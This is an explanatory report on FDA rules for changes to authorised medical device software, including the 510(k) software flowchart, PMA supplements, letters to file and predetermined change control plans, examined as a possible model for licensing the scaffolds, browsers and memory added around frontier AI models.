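# Medical device rules for changes to AI software as a model for licensing what is built around frontier AI

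## What does it mean to license changes to an AI system?

A licence to sell a product normally covers the product as the regulator examined it. This causes little difficulty for a hip implant, because the implant a hospital buys next year will closely match the one in the application. Software makers can change their product after the sale, sometimes overnight and on every machine at once, so a regulator who licenses software must also decide how far it may change before the licence no longer covers it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides this for medical device software. It authorises a device and then separates later changes that the manufacturer may make alone from those that need a fresh review.

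A similar problem arises with frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Developers and their customers keep adding software around these models, and the additions can make a model more capable without any new training. Several people have proposed licensing frontier models the way FDA licenses drugs and devices. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls FDA's method "approval regulation". Under this method, a firm must run tests before it may take a further step, such as releasing a product, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, a firm that expects a demanding reviewer has reason to test more than it otherwise would.

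### When software is a medical device

US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose. The statutory definition, which FDA reprints in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers instruments, machines, implants and similar articles, and their components, parts and accessories. Their purpose must be medical, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or affecting the structure or function of the body. The definition excludes products that achieve their main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, which is why most drugs are not devices. Congress has also excluded certain software functions.

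Under FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), a software function that meets the definition of a medical device counts as a device function whether it runs on a phone, on an ordinary computer or inside a machine. A program that analyses photographs of skin is ordinary software if a company sells it for retouching portraits, but it is a medical device if the company sells it to help doctors judge whether a mole might be cancerous, even if most of the code is the same.

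Software as a medical device is software that serves a medical purpose "without being part of a hardware medical device", such as the mole program on a dermatologist's laptop. FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* gives this definition, which was agreed by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators. Other device software is built into a physical device, like the software that controls a ventilator, or helps a factory make or maintain devices.

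### Three routes to authorisation

Before selling most devices that carry more than slight risk, a manufacturer must file a marketing submission and wait for FDA's permission. The type of submission depends on the risk and on whether a comparable device is already on the market. Since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, FDA has sorted devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice, and most of them skip premarket review. Class II devices also need special controls, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III is for devices for which these controls are not enough and which sustain life, matter greatly in preventing harm to health or present a potential unreasonable risk. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a new device falls into Class III automatically unless it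 is equivalent to a suitable device already on the market or FDA reclassifies it.

Most manufacturers avoid Class III through a 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer notifies FDA at least 90 days before marketing and argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully marketed, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If FDA agrees, it clears the device.

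The 510(k) standard is therefore comparative. FDA relies partly on its earlier judgement of the predicate and concentrates on how the new device differs. It expects more evidence when the differences that could affect safety or effectiveness are larger. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* notes that manufacturers usually choose a recently cleared predicate. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that about 98% of devices requiring premarket review reached the market through 510(k) clearance. That figure is more than a decade old and covers devices of every kind, but it gives a rough idea of how much the system relies on comparison.

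A manufacturer whose device has no existing device to be compared with can file a De Novo request if the device's risk is low to moderate. The manufacturer must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. When FDA grants the request, it also creates a new classification for that type of device. Later manufacturers can then use the device as a predicate, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. The first applicant's review therefore shapes the terms for later ones. Congress added this route in 1997 for devices that had failed a 510(k) comparison, and since 2012 manufacturers have been able to apply without failing one first, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*.

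Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for most Class III devices, and *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, an FDA page, calls it the most stringent type of device application. The manufacturer cannot rely on a predicate and must supply enough valid scientific evidence, typically from laboratory studies and clinical investigations, to assure FDA that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. This is close to licensing in the everyday sense, and the 2009 version of the page described an approved PMA as "in effect, a private license". Clearance, De Novo grant and premarket approval require different evidence, but all three are authorisations because the manufacturer may not market the device without the one that applies to it.

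### Intended use and the fixed product

Every route depends on intended use, the purpose for which FDA authorises the device. The federal regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines this as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and sales talk, from the product's design, or from the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. Knowing that doctors use an authorised device for something else does not by itself give the manufacturer a new intended use. But intended use can change after the sale. If a distributor buys the mole program and sells it for diagnosing eczema, the distributor has given it a new intended use and must supply labelling for that use, even though the code is unchanged.

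Intended use also limits what a manufacturer may change later, but the limit is not always clear. A new patient population or disease does not always create a new intended use. Under FDA's 510(k) guidance, it does when the difference may affect safety or effectiveness and comparison with the predicate device cannot adequately resolve that question.

This scheme works best when the product rarely changes. Reviewers examine a particular version and its test results, and FDA's guidance treats a modification that requires a new 510(k) as a new device. Redesigning an implant takes time and new tooling, so its manufacturer rarely makes such modifications. Developers of machine-learning software can retrain it repeatedly on data from actual use, and FDA recognises that this kind of development is iterative. Suppose the maker of the mole program produces one improvement a month and each needs a new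 510(k). With 90 days' notice for each, about three improvements would be waiting at any time while doctors kept using the weaker version. Letting every update through without review would also be risky, because an update that raises average accuracy can lower it for some patients, and it would reach all of them quickly.

Frequent changes also limit what a regulator can learn after release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with a hip implant because the implants are similar enough. Complaints collected over three months about a program that changes monthly may concern three different products. Since 2022, FDA has been able to authorise some planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, so the manufacturer does not have to make a new submission for each one.

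### A coding agent that changes without training

Carpenter and Ezell describe frontier AI systems as usually general-purpose and expensive to develop, with capabilities that people can misuse and risks to society as a whole. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A model needs software built around it to do long pieces of work. A scaffold is the software that prompts the model, keeps its memory, divides up its work and runs it in a loop. A tool integration is a connection that lets the model act through other software or equipment, such as a browser, a command line or a laboratory instrument. The model's developer may build both, and anyone else who does so is an integrator.

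Suppose a regulator has licensed a frontier model and a software company uses it as a coding agent. The company's scaffold gives the model a bug report and the relevant files. The model proposes an edit, and the scaffold applies it and runs the project's tests. The scaffold sends any error messages back to the model for another attempt, until the tests pass. The agent works through a command line in a closed workspace with no internet connection, and it starts each job with no record of earlier ones.

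The company then adds a browser. The agent can now look up documentation, but it can also send data to outside sites, download programs and read web pages where strangers have planted instructions for it. A few weeks later the company adds a memory to the scaffold, which saves the model's notes and inserts the relevant ones into later prompts. This lets the agent pursue a task across many sessions and reuse what it learned about one system when it works on another. It also lets a false or malicious note influence later jobs. Nobody has retrained the model, so its weights are still those the regulator reviewed.

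How much such additions raise a model's capability, and on which tasks, has to be measured. Drawing on earlier research, Carpenter and Ezell include scaffolds among the modifications that can change a system's risk, and they add that such modifications make it harder to define what counts as a new unit for the regulator to approve. A drug regulator can define the unit as a particular molecule. Defining the coding agent by its weights would miss the changes made to it, because the weights are the only part of the system that has stayed the same.

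A rule that applies only when a model is trained will not cover the coding agent's new browser and memory. A compute threshold is one such rule, imposing duties once the number of arithmetic operations in training passes a set figure. A regulator could also require a licence for each training run. Training is a practical point to regulate because large runs need large data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the companies supplying the computing power may be able to observe a run that the developer has not reported. But connecting a browser involves no further training, so it neither counts towards the threshold nor requires a new licence. Carpenter and Ezell also describe a regulator that lacks information because it knows the original model well when it makes its decision but never sees the modified one. This is the regulator's position with the coding agent. A rule tied to deployment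 or to measured capability could cover the change, but only if someone had a duty to report it or to test the system again.

### What a licence for changes would have to settle

No government now issues a formal licence that covers a frontier model together with later changes to its scaffolds and tools. For now, a "licensed model" means one that a regulator would have authorised under a proposed regime. Some US officials compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but the executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear even which models it covers.

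Could a licence modelled on medical device authorisation, including its rules for later changes, cover the scaffolds and tools that make a frontier model more capable without new training? Such a licence would have to specify what the regulator authorised, which changes require another review and who must report them.

The regulator may have authorised only the weights, in which case the licence doesn't cover the browser or the memory. Or it may have authorised a baseline configuration, meaning the exact model version, scaffold, tools and permissions under review. Device law leans towards the wider view because its definition of a device includes components and accessories, but it can also rely on a stated medical purpose. "Writing software" is a much broader purpose, which covers both repairing a hospital's booking system and writing a program to break into one.

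A company that edits its prompts several times a day could not file an application for each edit, so only some changes could reopen the review. One possible criterion, taken from the 510(k) test, is whether the change raises different questions of safety. Rewording an instruction about code style probably doesn't, but adding a browser probably does, because nobody had to ask how the agent would handle hostile web pages while it worked in a closed workspace.

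Reporting may be the hardest of these to assign. A device manufacturer usually knows its own product and files its own submission. In the coding example, the developer knows the model but may not know that a customer has connected a browser to it. The customer knows about the browser, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies deploying a model may lack the expertise, resources and access to proprietary information needed to test it as rigorously as its developer could.

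## Which changes to an authorised medical device need a fresh review?

The manufacturer of an authorised device is the first to judge whether a change needs a fresh review. It applies one of two legal tests, depending on how the device reached the market.

### Significant effects and any effects

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in its intended use. The rule covers 510(k) devices and De Novo devices that FDA has not exempted. The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until FDA clears it. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which FDA still lists as final, explains how the agency interprets this rule for software.

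A manufacturer must file a new 510(k) if it concludes that a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, even if its tests turn up nothing unexpected. Improvements count as well as harms, so a change intended to make a device significantly safer or more effective will probably need a new 510(k). Smaller effects fall outside the rule, but the regulation gives no measure of significance, and FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" differently.

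The test for devices with premarket approval (PMA) is broader. Under 21 CFR 814.39(a), the manufacturer must file a PMA supplement before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, according to FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*. Unlike the 510(k) test, this rule does not require the effect to be significant. If the mole program from the previous section had a PMA, a retrained version that caught slightly more cancers would need a supplement. Under the 510(k) test, its maker could argue that the gain was too small to need a new review.

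Manufacturers can file several kinds of PMA supplement, depending on the change. A new indication (a disease or patient group for which the manufacturer offers the device) can require substantial clinical data and a full review. A minor software change may qualify for a quicker joint review with FDA, and some labelling and manufacturing changes that make a device safer can take effect before FDA approves them in writing. Changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness generally go into a periodic report, except for trivial ones such as a new label colour.

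A 510(k), by contrast, cannot be amended or supplemented. FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* explains that the manufacturer must file a new one, though it may be able to use the shorter Special 510(k) if the intended use and fundamental technology stay the same. FDA therefore receives regular reports of many minor changes to PMA devices, but it may not learn of a minor change to a 510(k) device for years.

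### The software flowchart

For software changes in 510(k) devices, FDA recommends, but does not require, a flowchart of four questions. The manufacturer answers them for each change separately and for simultaneous changes together, always comparing the changed device with the last cleared version. It then either concludes that it probably needs a new 510(k) or records its reasoning and goes ahead without one.

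Question 1 is whether the manufacturer is making the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device. Removing a vulnerability usually qualifies, as does adding encryption and a passcode for remote users. If the manufacturer finds any other effect, it goes on to the next question.

Question 2 is whether the change only restores the device to its cleared specification. FDA illustrates this with two laboratory analysers that have almost the same fault: they merge new chemical reagent records with old ones. In one, the cause is a coding error, and correcting it makes the analyser behave as specified, so the manufacturer can document the fix and release it. In the other, the cause is a badly worded requirement, so the manufacturer must change the specification as well as the code and go on to question 3.

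Question 3 concerns risk and has two parts. Under the first, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k) if three things are true:

- The change creates or alters a hazard, a hazardous situation or one of its causes.
- The resulting harm could be serious, meaning an injury that needs professional medical treatment, permanent impairment or death.
- The cleared device does not already control the risk effectively.

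The manufacturer rates the harm before taking safeguards into account. It may have to rely on severity alone, because software failures tend to be systematic and traditional statistics cannot give their probability. In one of FDA's examples, a brain-activity monitor gains a new measurement. An error in calculating it could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, so the manufacturer must file for a fresh review. Removing a measurement that customers do not use creates no such risk.

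The second part is whether the change adds or modifies a safeguard against significant harm. FDA gives the example of a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. A manufacturer that lets the instrument's tip move further before the robot stops needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the wider tolerance safe. A manufacturer can go on to question 4 if it only improves the calculation and keeps the cleared limit on movement, or if it adds a redundant safeguard to one that already works.

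Question 4 is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use. An analyser that becomes 20% faster because samples spend less time reacting with chemicals needs review, since the results may change, but one that becomes 5% faster because it moves samples more efficiently does not. A change to an algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms needs review because it alters how many real events the device catches and how many false alarms it raises.

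The four answers do not always determine whether a change needs a new 510(k). FDA warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require one even if the performance claims and the risks look the same. The manufacturer must also test every change, and go through the flowchart again if a result is unexpected.

### One program, three changes

Suppose FDA has cleared the mole program through a 510(k). Its maker finds a flaw in the login page that could let an intruder reach patients' photographs, and writes a patch. If the patch changes nothing else, the answer to question 1 is yes. The company documents the change and can release the patch after testing it. If the patch also replaces the code that decodes photographs and slightly alters their colours, the answer is no, because colour might affect how the program classifies a mole.

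Next, the company retrains the model on a larger collection of photographs. This is neither a security patch nor a return to the cleared specification. Retraining could make the model worse on some types of mole, which would be a new cause of missed and potentially fatal cancers. The company might argue under question 3 that the doctor's own examination already controls that risk. It would still have to answer question 4, and retraining can change the share of cancers the program catches and the number of false alarms. None of FDA's worked examples involves retraining, but the heart-rhythm algorithm is a close parallel. The company probably needs a new 510(k). It has little room to argue otherwise if it retrained the model to improve diagnosis significantly.

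Finally, the company wants to advertise the program for diagnosing eczema as well. The software flowchart does not cover changes to the indications, so the company consults a companion document, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). Under that guidance, adding a disease, condition or patient population probably requires a new 510(k). Rewriting the instructions can also require one. In FDA's example, a device is meant for people with symptoms, but its new instructions recommend daily use without symptoms, which extends it to healthy people. Dropping one of several cleared indications usually needs no review.

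The same guidance covers claims that a device works with other equipment. If a manufacturer says that its infusion pump can now take readings from a type of device that the earlier 510(k) did not mention, it will probably have to file a new one. The more the system depends on the other device, the stronger the case for review. Adding a connection of this kind is the nearest equivalent in the 510(k) rules to giving a coding agent a browser.

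### The manufacturer as judge

When a manufacturer decides that a change does not need a new 510(k), it writes an internal record, often called a letter to file, and releases the change. FDA expects the record to describe the change and the reason for it, compare the device with the last cleared version and justify the conclusion. Answering each question yes or no is not enough, because an investigator must be able to follow the reasoning. FDA's quality rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, require manufacturers to keep these records, and an FDA investigator can ask to see them. The manufacturer's next 510(k) should also mention earlier changes that FDA did not review, but only those to features that the first 510(k) would have described.

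This arrangement has practical advantages. Devices change often, and FDA argues that flexible wording lets it step in only when necessary. If every patch needed a 510(k), a known security hole could stay open for about three months while the manufacturer waited. The manufacturer also knows its own code and test results better than an outside reviewer would. FDA tried to redraw the line in draft guidance published in 2011, but the National Law Review recounts that the draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again.

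The weakness is that the manufacturer has a stake in the decision, since filing costs money and delays the release. A reviewer sees an unnecessary 510(k), but a wrong decision not to file goes into the company's own records, where it may stay unnoticed. Such a decision can still harm the company, because it means the company has been selling a device without permission.

FDA sometimes discovers years later that a company changed a device without seeking a fresh review. On July 14, 2026, it posted a warning letter to Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions about a software update released in October 2022. The company had analysed the update and written a letter to file instead of submitting a new 510(k), which FDA concluded was required. According to *A note too far* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, the disagreement was over one answer at one decision point in the company's assessment.

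ICU Medical's case depended less on judgement. The trade publication 24x7 reported that the company's internal assessments of changes to its infusion pumps had found new or significantly modified risks. The company's own procedures called for a new 510(k) in that situation, but it had not filed one. FDA said in a warning letter of April 4, 2025 that a label stating that it had not reviewed the software was not enough.

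A manufacturer can violate the rules by having poor evidence for a change, even if the change itself might have been harmless. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a warning letter that FDA sent to Abbott over changes to a blood-testing cartridge. FDA found Abbott's tests inadequate and said the company should have compared the modified device directly with the original.

Inspectors also look at what a company claims. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes an October 2024 inspection of Exer Labs. The company had listed its product with FDA as exercise-measuring equipment, which is exempt from the 510(k) requirement, but inspectors found it marketing the product as an AI algorithm to screen for, diagnose and treat neurological and musculoskeletal disorders. AGG's *Step by Step* describes another case, in which FDA discovered an unauthorised modification through an inspection, with no indication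 that a competitor had complained.

Such cases show that self-assessment has some outside check, but not how well the check works. Manufacturers keep letters to file internally, so warning letters don't show how many exist or what share FDA would dispute.

Self-assessment would probably be harder to rely on for a general-purpose AI system. The mole program's maker can list its main hazards fairly easily, since they are mostly missed cancers and false alarms. The developer of a coding agent would have to consider everything that people might do with working software. If asked whether a change creates "new risks", that developer could much more easily answer no in good faith and be wrong.

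### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The flowchart also depends on someone deciding to make a change. Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* describes a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release. The mole program would be adaptive if it adjusted its own weights every week using biopsy results from the clinics that use it.

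Early AI devices were locked largely because this was the simplest way to keep them within their authorisation. If a program kept learning in use, its maker would have no obvious point at which to work through the four questions, and any week's learning might significantly affect performance. The maker of a locked program could still retrain it in the laboratory, but would usually have to file again before releasing the retrained version.

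Few companies reported retraining their AI devices on new data. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced 416 AI devices through FDA's public records up to July 2023. They found reported updates for 101 devices, but reported retraining for only six. By contrast, 55 had gained a new prediction task, such as when a program for detecting wrist fractures expanded to ankles and elbows. Wu and colleagues infer that companies have a stronger financial incentive to add features than to retrain, and also point to the cost of data, computing and regulation. Their count includes only changes that went back to FDA, so it would miss any retraining that a company recorded in a letter to file.

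Locking a model does not keep its performance constant, because the patients and equipment around it can change. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, call the choice between authorising one version and allowing the algorithm to keep learning the "update problem". They argue that regulators should concentrate on whether the system is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. In their view, the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks, and Babic and colleagues name three of them:

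- **Covariate shift** is a change in the cases an algorithm receives. A clinic might buy a new camera, or start seeing older patients.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between the input and the correct answer. Doctors might revise the criteria for calling a mole cancerous, so that the same photograph should now get a different label.
- **Instability** means that small differences in the data can produce large differences in the output, so two patients with nearly identical moles might get opposite results.

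All three can affect a program whose code has not changed since FDA cleared it. The manufacturer has modified nothing, so the 510(k) questions would never arise.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that a locked model can perform poorly at a new hospital, and that updating it for that hospital can make it worse at the original one. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, each with data from one of three US hospitals, and tested each model at the other two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model trained at the National Institutes of Health scored 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. After retraining on 5,000 of that hospital's images, it scored 0.883 there, but its score at its original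 hospital fell from 0.835 to 0.691. Across all six pairings, retraining on average raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176.

These were research models, and the team used a simple method, retraining them only on the new hospital's images. Mixing in images from the original hospital might have reduced the losses. The results still support requiring review of a retrained model, since an update that helps one hospital can harm patients at another. They also support the argument of Babic and colleagues that leaving a model unchanged does not guarantee safety.

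The coding agent's memory raises a form of the update problem, because the agent keeps saving notes without anyone releasing a new version for a reviewer to examine. If only the developer's changes triggered a review, adding the memory would trigger one, but the notes the agent later saves in it would not.

Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to put continuous monitoring and risk assessment ahead of detailed advance plans for algorithm changes. The FDA had proposed such plans in an April 2019 discussion paper and later built its policy on pre-approved changes around them.

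## How does a predetermined change control plan work?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets FDA review a change before the manufacturer has made it. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and FDA reviews this plan along with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new marketing submission, provided it follows the plan. A plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new review. Manufacturers still handle smaller changes under the ordinary rules, for example with a letter to file.

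Suppose the maker of the mole program wants to retrain its model every six months. It would probably need a new 510(k) each time unless it had a plan, which lets FDA examine the retraining method and the acceptance criteria once, at the start. Acceptance criteria are the test results a change must reach before release. The company must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to FDA, but it keeps it in its own records. FDA therefore permits an update without seeing the retrained model or its test results, so much depends on how precisely the plan defines the retraining method and the acceptance criteria.

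### From a proposal to a statute

The 2019 discussion paper covered only software based on AI and machine learning, and included 18 questions for the public. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that manufacturers could include plans in their submissions to the agency for some time before Congress passed legislation on them.

On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer change a device without a PMA supplement or a new 510(k) if the change is consistent with a plan FDA has approved or cleared. The changed device must stay within its intended use. FDA may require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

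Section 515C applies to many kinds of devices, but FDA's first guidance on it was for AI. FDA published a draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the two differed little in the changes they allowed or the parts a plan needed. The most notable difference was that the scope widened from machine learning to AI in general. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the final version also added several sections, including one on version control. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

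FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and lists this version as current. The FDA Group, which publishes a newsletter on the agency, reported that FDA had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December 2024 text had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order. The mechanics seem to have stayed the same. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a reissued text with the same three-part plan, decision flowchart and six hypothetical cases as the December 2024 version.

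FDA has moved more slowly on guidance for devices in general. It published a draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, in August 2024, and its website still marked the document as a draft in May 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes the final version on its "A-list" for the fiscal year, which ended on September 30, 2026.

### Getting a plan authorised

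A manufacturer can file a plan with an original PMA application, a De Novo request or a 510(k), or with a later submission for a device already on sale. FDA can authorise the plan only as part of its decision on the device. It must conclude that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to its predicate, with every listed modification taken into account.

FDA expects some discussion of the plan with the manufacturer during the review. If they cannot resolve the plan's problems, FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. An ambitious plan therefore need not prevent authorisation, but it can delay it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) suggests that manufacturers worried about a late launch could leave the plan out of the first submission and file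 it with the first change instead.

FDA also considers whether the manufacturer can be trusted to carry out the plan. It must refuse a plan in a PMA if the company's manufacturing does not meet the quality rules. It can withhold 510(k) clearance if failures to meet those rules are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. The rules matter more than usual under a plan because, after authorisation, the company uses its own quality system to decide whether an update is ready for patients.

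### Describing the changes

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The description lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the characteristics and performance the device should have afterwards. FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, meaning it can show that the software meets its specification and works for its users. "Improve the model over time" would be too vague. "Retrain the model on new photographs to reduce false alarms, while still catching at least as many cancers" is closer to what FDA wants, though a real plan would add figures.

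FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable:

- Changes to measured performance, such as retraining on new data from the same population and the same kind of input.
- Changes to inputs and compatibility, such as accepting images from another make of scanner, adding the patient's age as an input or supporting a new operating system.
- Some changes to use, such as offering the device specifically for a group of patients who were already within the population FDA authorised but for whom the manufacturer had too little data at first.

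Every planned change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. Under the statute, changes can't take the device beyond its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA adds that changes should generally stay within the device's indications, because it considers most new indications too hard to assess in advance. It may allow a few exceptions, such as an indication that specifies use with an additional device or component. For the coding agent, the nearest equivalent would be approving a new tool integration before anyone has built it.

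Even a change that fits one of these types may not qualify. FDA weighs the benefits and risks of each device, so it might accept a change in one device's plan and reject the same change in another's.

### Testing the changes

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The first of its four components is data management. Here the manufacturer explains where new data will come from, which patients will be included and how it will determine the correct answer for each case. FDA calls this method the reference standard. For the mole program, it might be a biopsy result or the agreement of several dermatologists.

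Test data must stay separate from training data, and FDA says it should generally come from different sites. A model can do well on photographs it was trained on without having learned anything useful about new patients. If the company tests many versions on the same photographs, its developers gradually learn which versions do well on that set, and later scores may also overstate how well the program works. FDA therefore asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

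The protocol's next component, retraining, identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data, a fixed date or a detected drift in the cases the device receives. If the company wants to change the network's architecture, for example by adding layers, as well as adjust its weights, it must justify each architectural change. It should also explain how it will keep the model from fitting its new training data too closely.

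For performance evaluation, the manufacturer specifies the study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria (the results required) for every change. It must check the features it meant to leave alone as well as the one it meant to improve, since retraining a model to catch more cancers could also make it flag more harmless moles. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it, because a comparison with the previous version alone could miss a slow decline.

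If a change fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, the protocol must commit the company to recording the result and not releasing the change. The company may run the test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A corrupted test file might qualify, but a retrained model that misses too many cancers would not.

The final component, update procedures, covers release and what follows. The manufacturer explains how it will install the update, check cybersecurity, inform users and revise the label. It also describes how it will monitor the device's performance in real use, including for particular groups of patients. FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling an update back to an earlier version, and what they will do about past patients whose results would differ under the new version.

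A reviewer needs to see which of these methods applies to which change. FDA suggests a traceability table, with a row for each change and a column for each component of the protocol. Its sample contains only labels, such as "Method A", with references to the pages that describe each method. Several changes can share a method, and all three changes in the sample use the same update procedure. A fuller table for the mole program might look like this:

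| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce false alarms | New photographs with biopsy results; test set from separate clinics | Adjust weights once enough new photographs are available | Significantly fewer false alarms, with no unacceptable loss in cancers caught | Release to all clinics with new performance figures |
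| Accept two more phone cameras | The same moles photographed with old and new phones | None | Results equivalent to those from the original camera | Add the phones to the compatibility list |
| Improve results for patients over 80 | Additional photographs from this age group | Adjust weights using the enlarged data set | More cancers caught in this group, with no unacceptable loss in others | Release to all clinics with results by age |

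If the company later wants to support a third phone, the plan covers that change only if the table lists it and a test for it, so nobody has to argue about whether it fits the plan's general idea.

### Assessing the changes together

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer examines the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the original device with versions that each contain one change, then considers how one change affects another and what happens when all are made. It also explains how the tests will keep the device safe and effective.

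Changes that are each harmless may cause problems when combined. The mole program's maker might show that a new phone camera gives equivalent results with the original model, and that a retrained model does better with the original camera. Neither test shows how well the retrained model works on photographs from the new phone. FDA also wants manufacturers to consider how changes to the AI model affect the device's hardware and other software.

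IMDRF goes a little further, saying manufacturers should keep monitoring the cumulative effect as they make changes. The assessment in the original plan is a prediction, because most of the changes do not exist when the manufacturer writes it.

### Deciding whether a change is covered

Before making a change, the manufacturer checks whether it appears in the description of modifications. If it doesn't, the ordinary rules apply. For software in a 510(k) device, that means using the four-question flowchart from the previous section to decide whether a new submission is needed.

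If the plan includes the change and the manufacturer has followed the modification protocol, it documents the change and releases it. If it hasn't followed the protocol, FDA considers it likely that a new submission is needed, because the plan should contain only changes important enough to need one without the plan.

FDA's guidance illustrates the second check with a program that recommends ventilator settings. The program's plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. The manufacturer collects new data and retrains the model, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Because FDA agreed to the change but not to this method of testing it, the manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the example includes no evidence that the retrained model is worse.

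This strictness makes sense because FDA has no test results of its own and relies on the company to use the agreed test. A company that could choose another test after seeing its data might pick one that its update happened to pass.

### Improvements and new abilities

FDA invented six cases to show the limits of a plan. In one, software monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The model's sensitivity, the share of real events it catches, may fall below the original device's only by an amount small enough to be acceptable, called the non-inferiority margin. In one version of the case, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer may release the update.

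In another version, retraining does not change the false-alarm rate or the sensitivity, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict a patient's instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's indications. FDA requires a new submission because the plan did not include this ability or any method for testing such predictions.

The new ability, which the manufacturer had not set out to create, might well save lives. But the existing tests measure only how well the model recognises instability that has already started. A false prediction could lead doctors to treat a patient who would have stayed stable, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

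FDA's reasoning in this case assumes that the manufacturer wants to claim the ability, and the guidance does not cover what should happen if the manufacturer discovers the ability but does not claim it. This gap may be minor for a monitor, since doctors cannot easily use a prediction that the device never displays. It would matter more for a frontier model, because users can ask the model to do things that its developer has never advertised. A plan that dealt only with new claims would therefore miss some new capabilities.

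Another FDA example is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to raise sensitivity to a stated level and to support more X-ray machines. The manufacturer does both without a new submission. It then uses the same images to train the software to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the feeding-tube function, but the manufacturer must make a new submission because the plan did not mention it.

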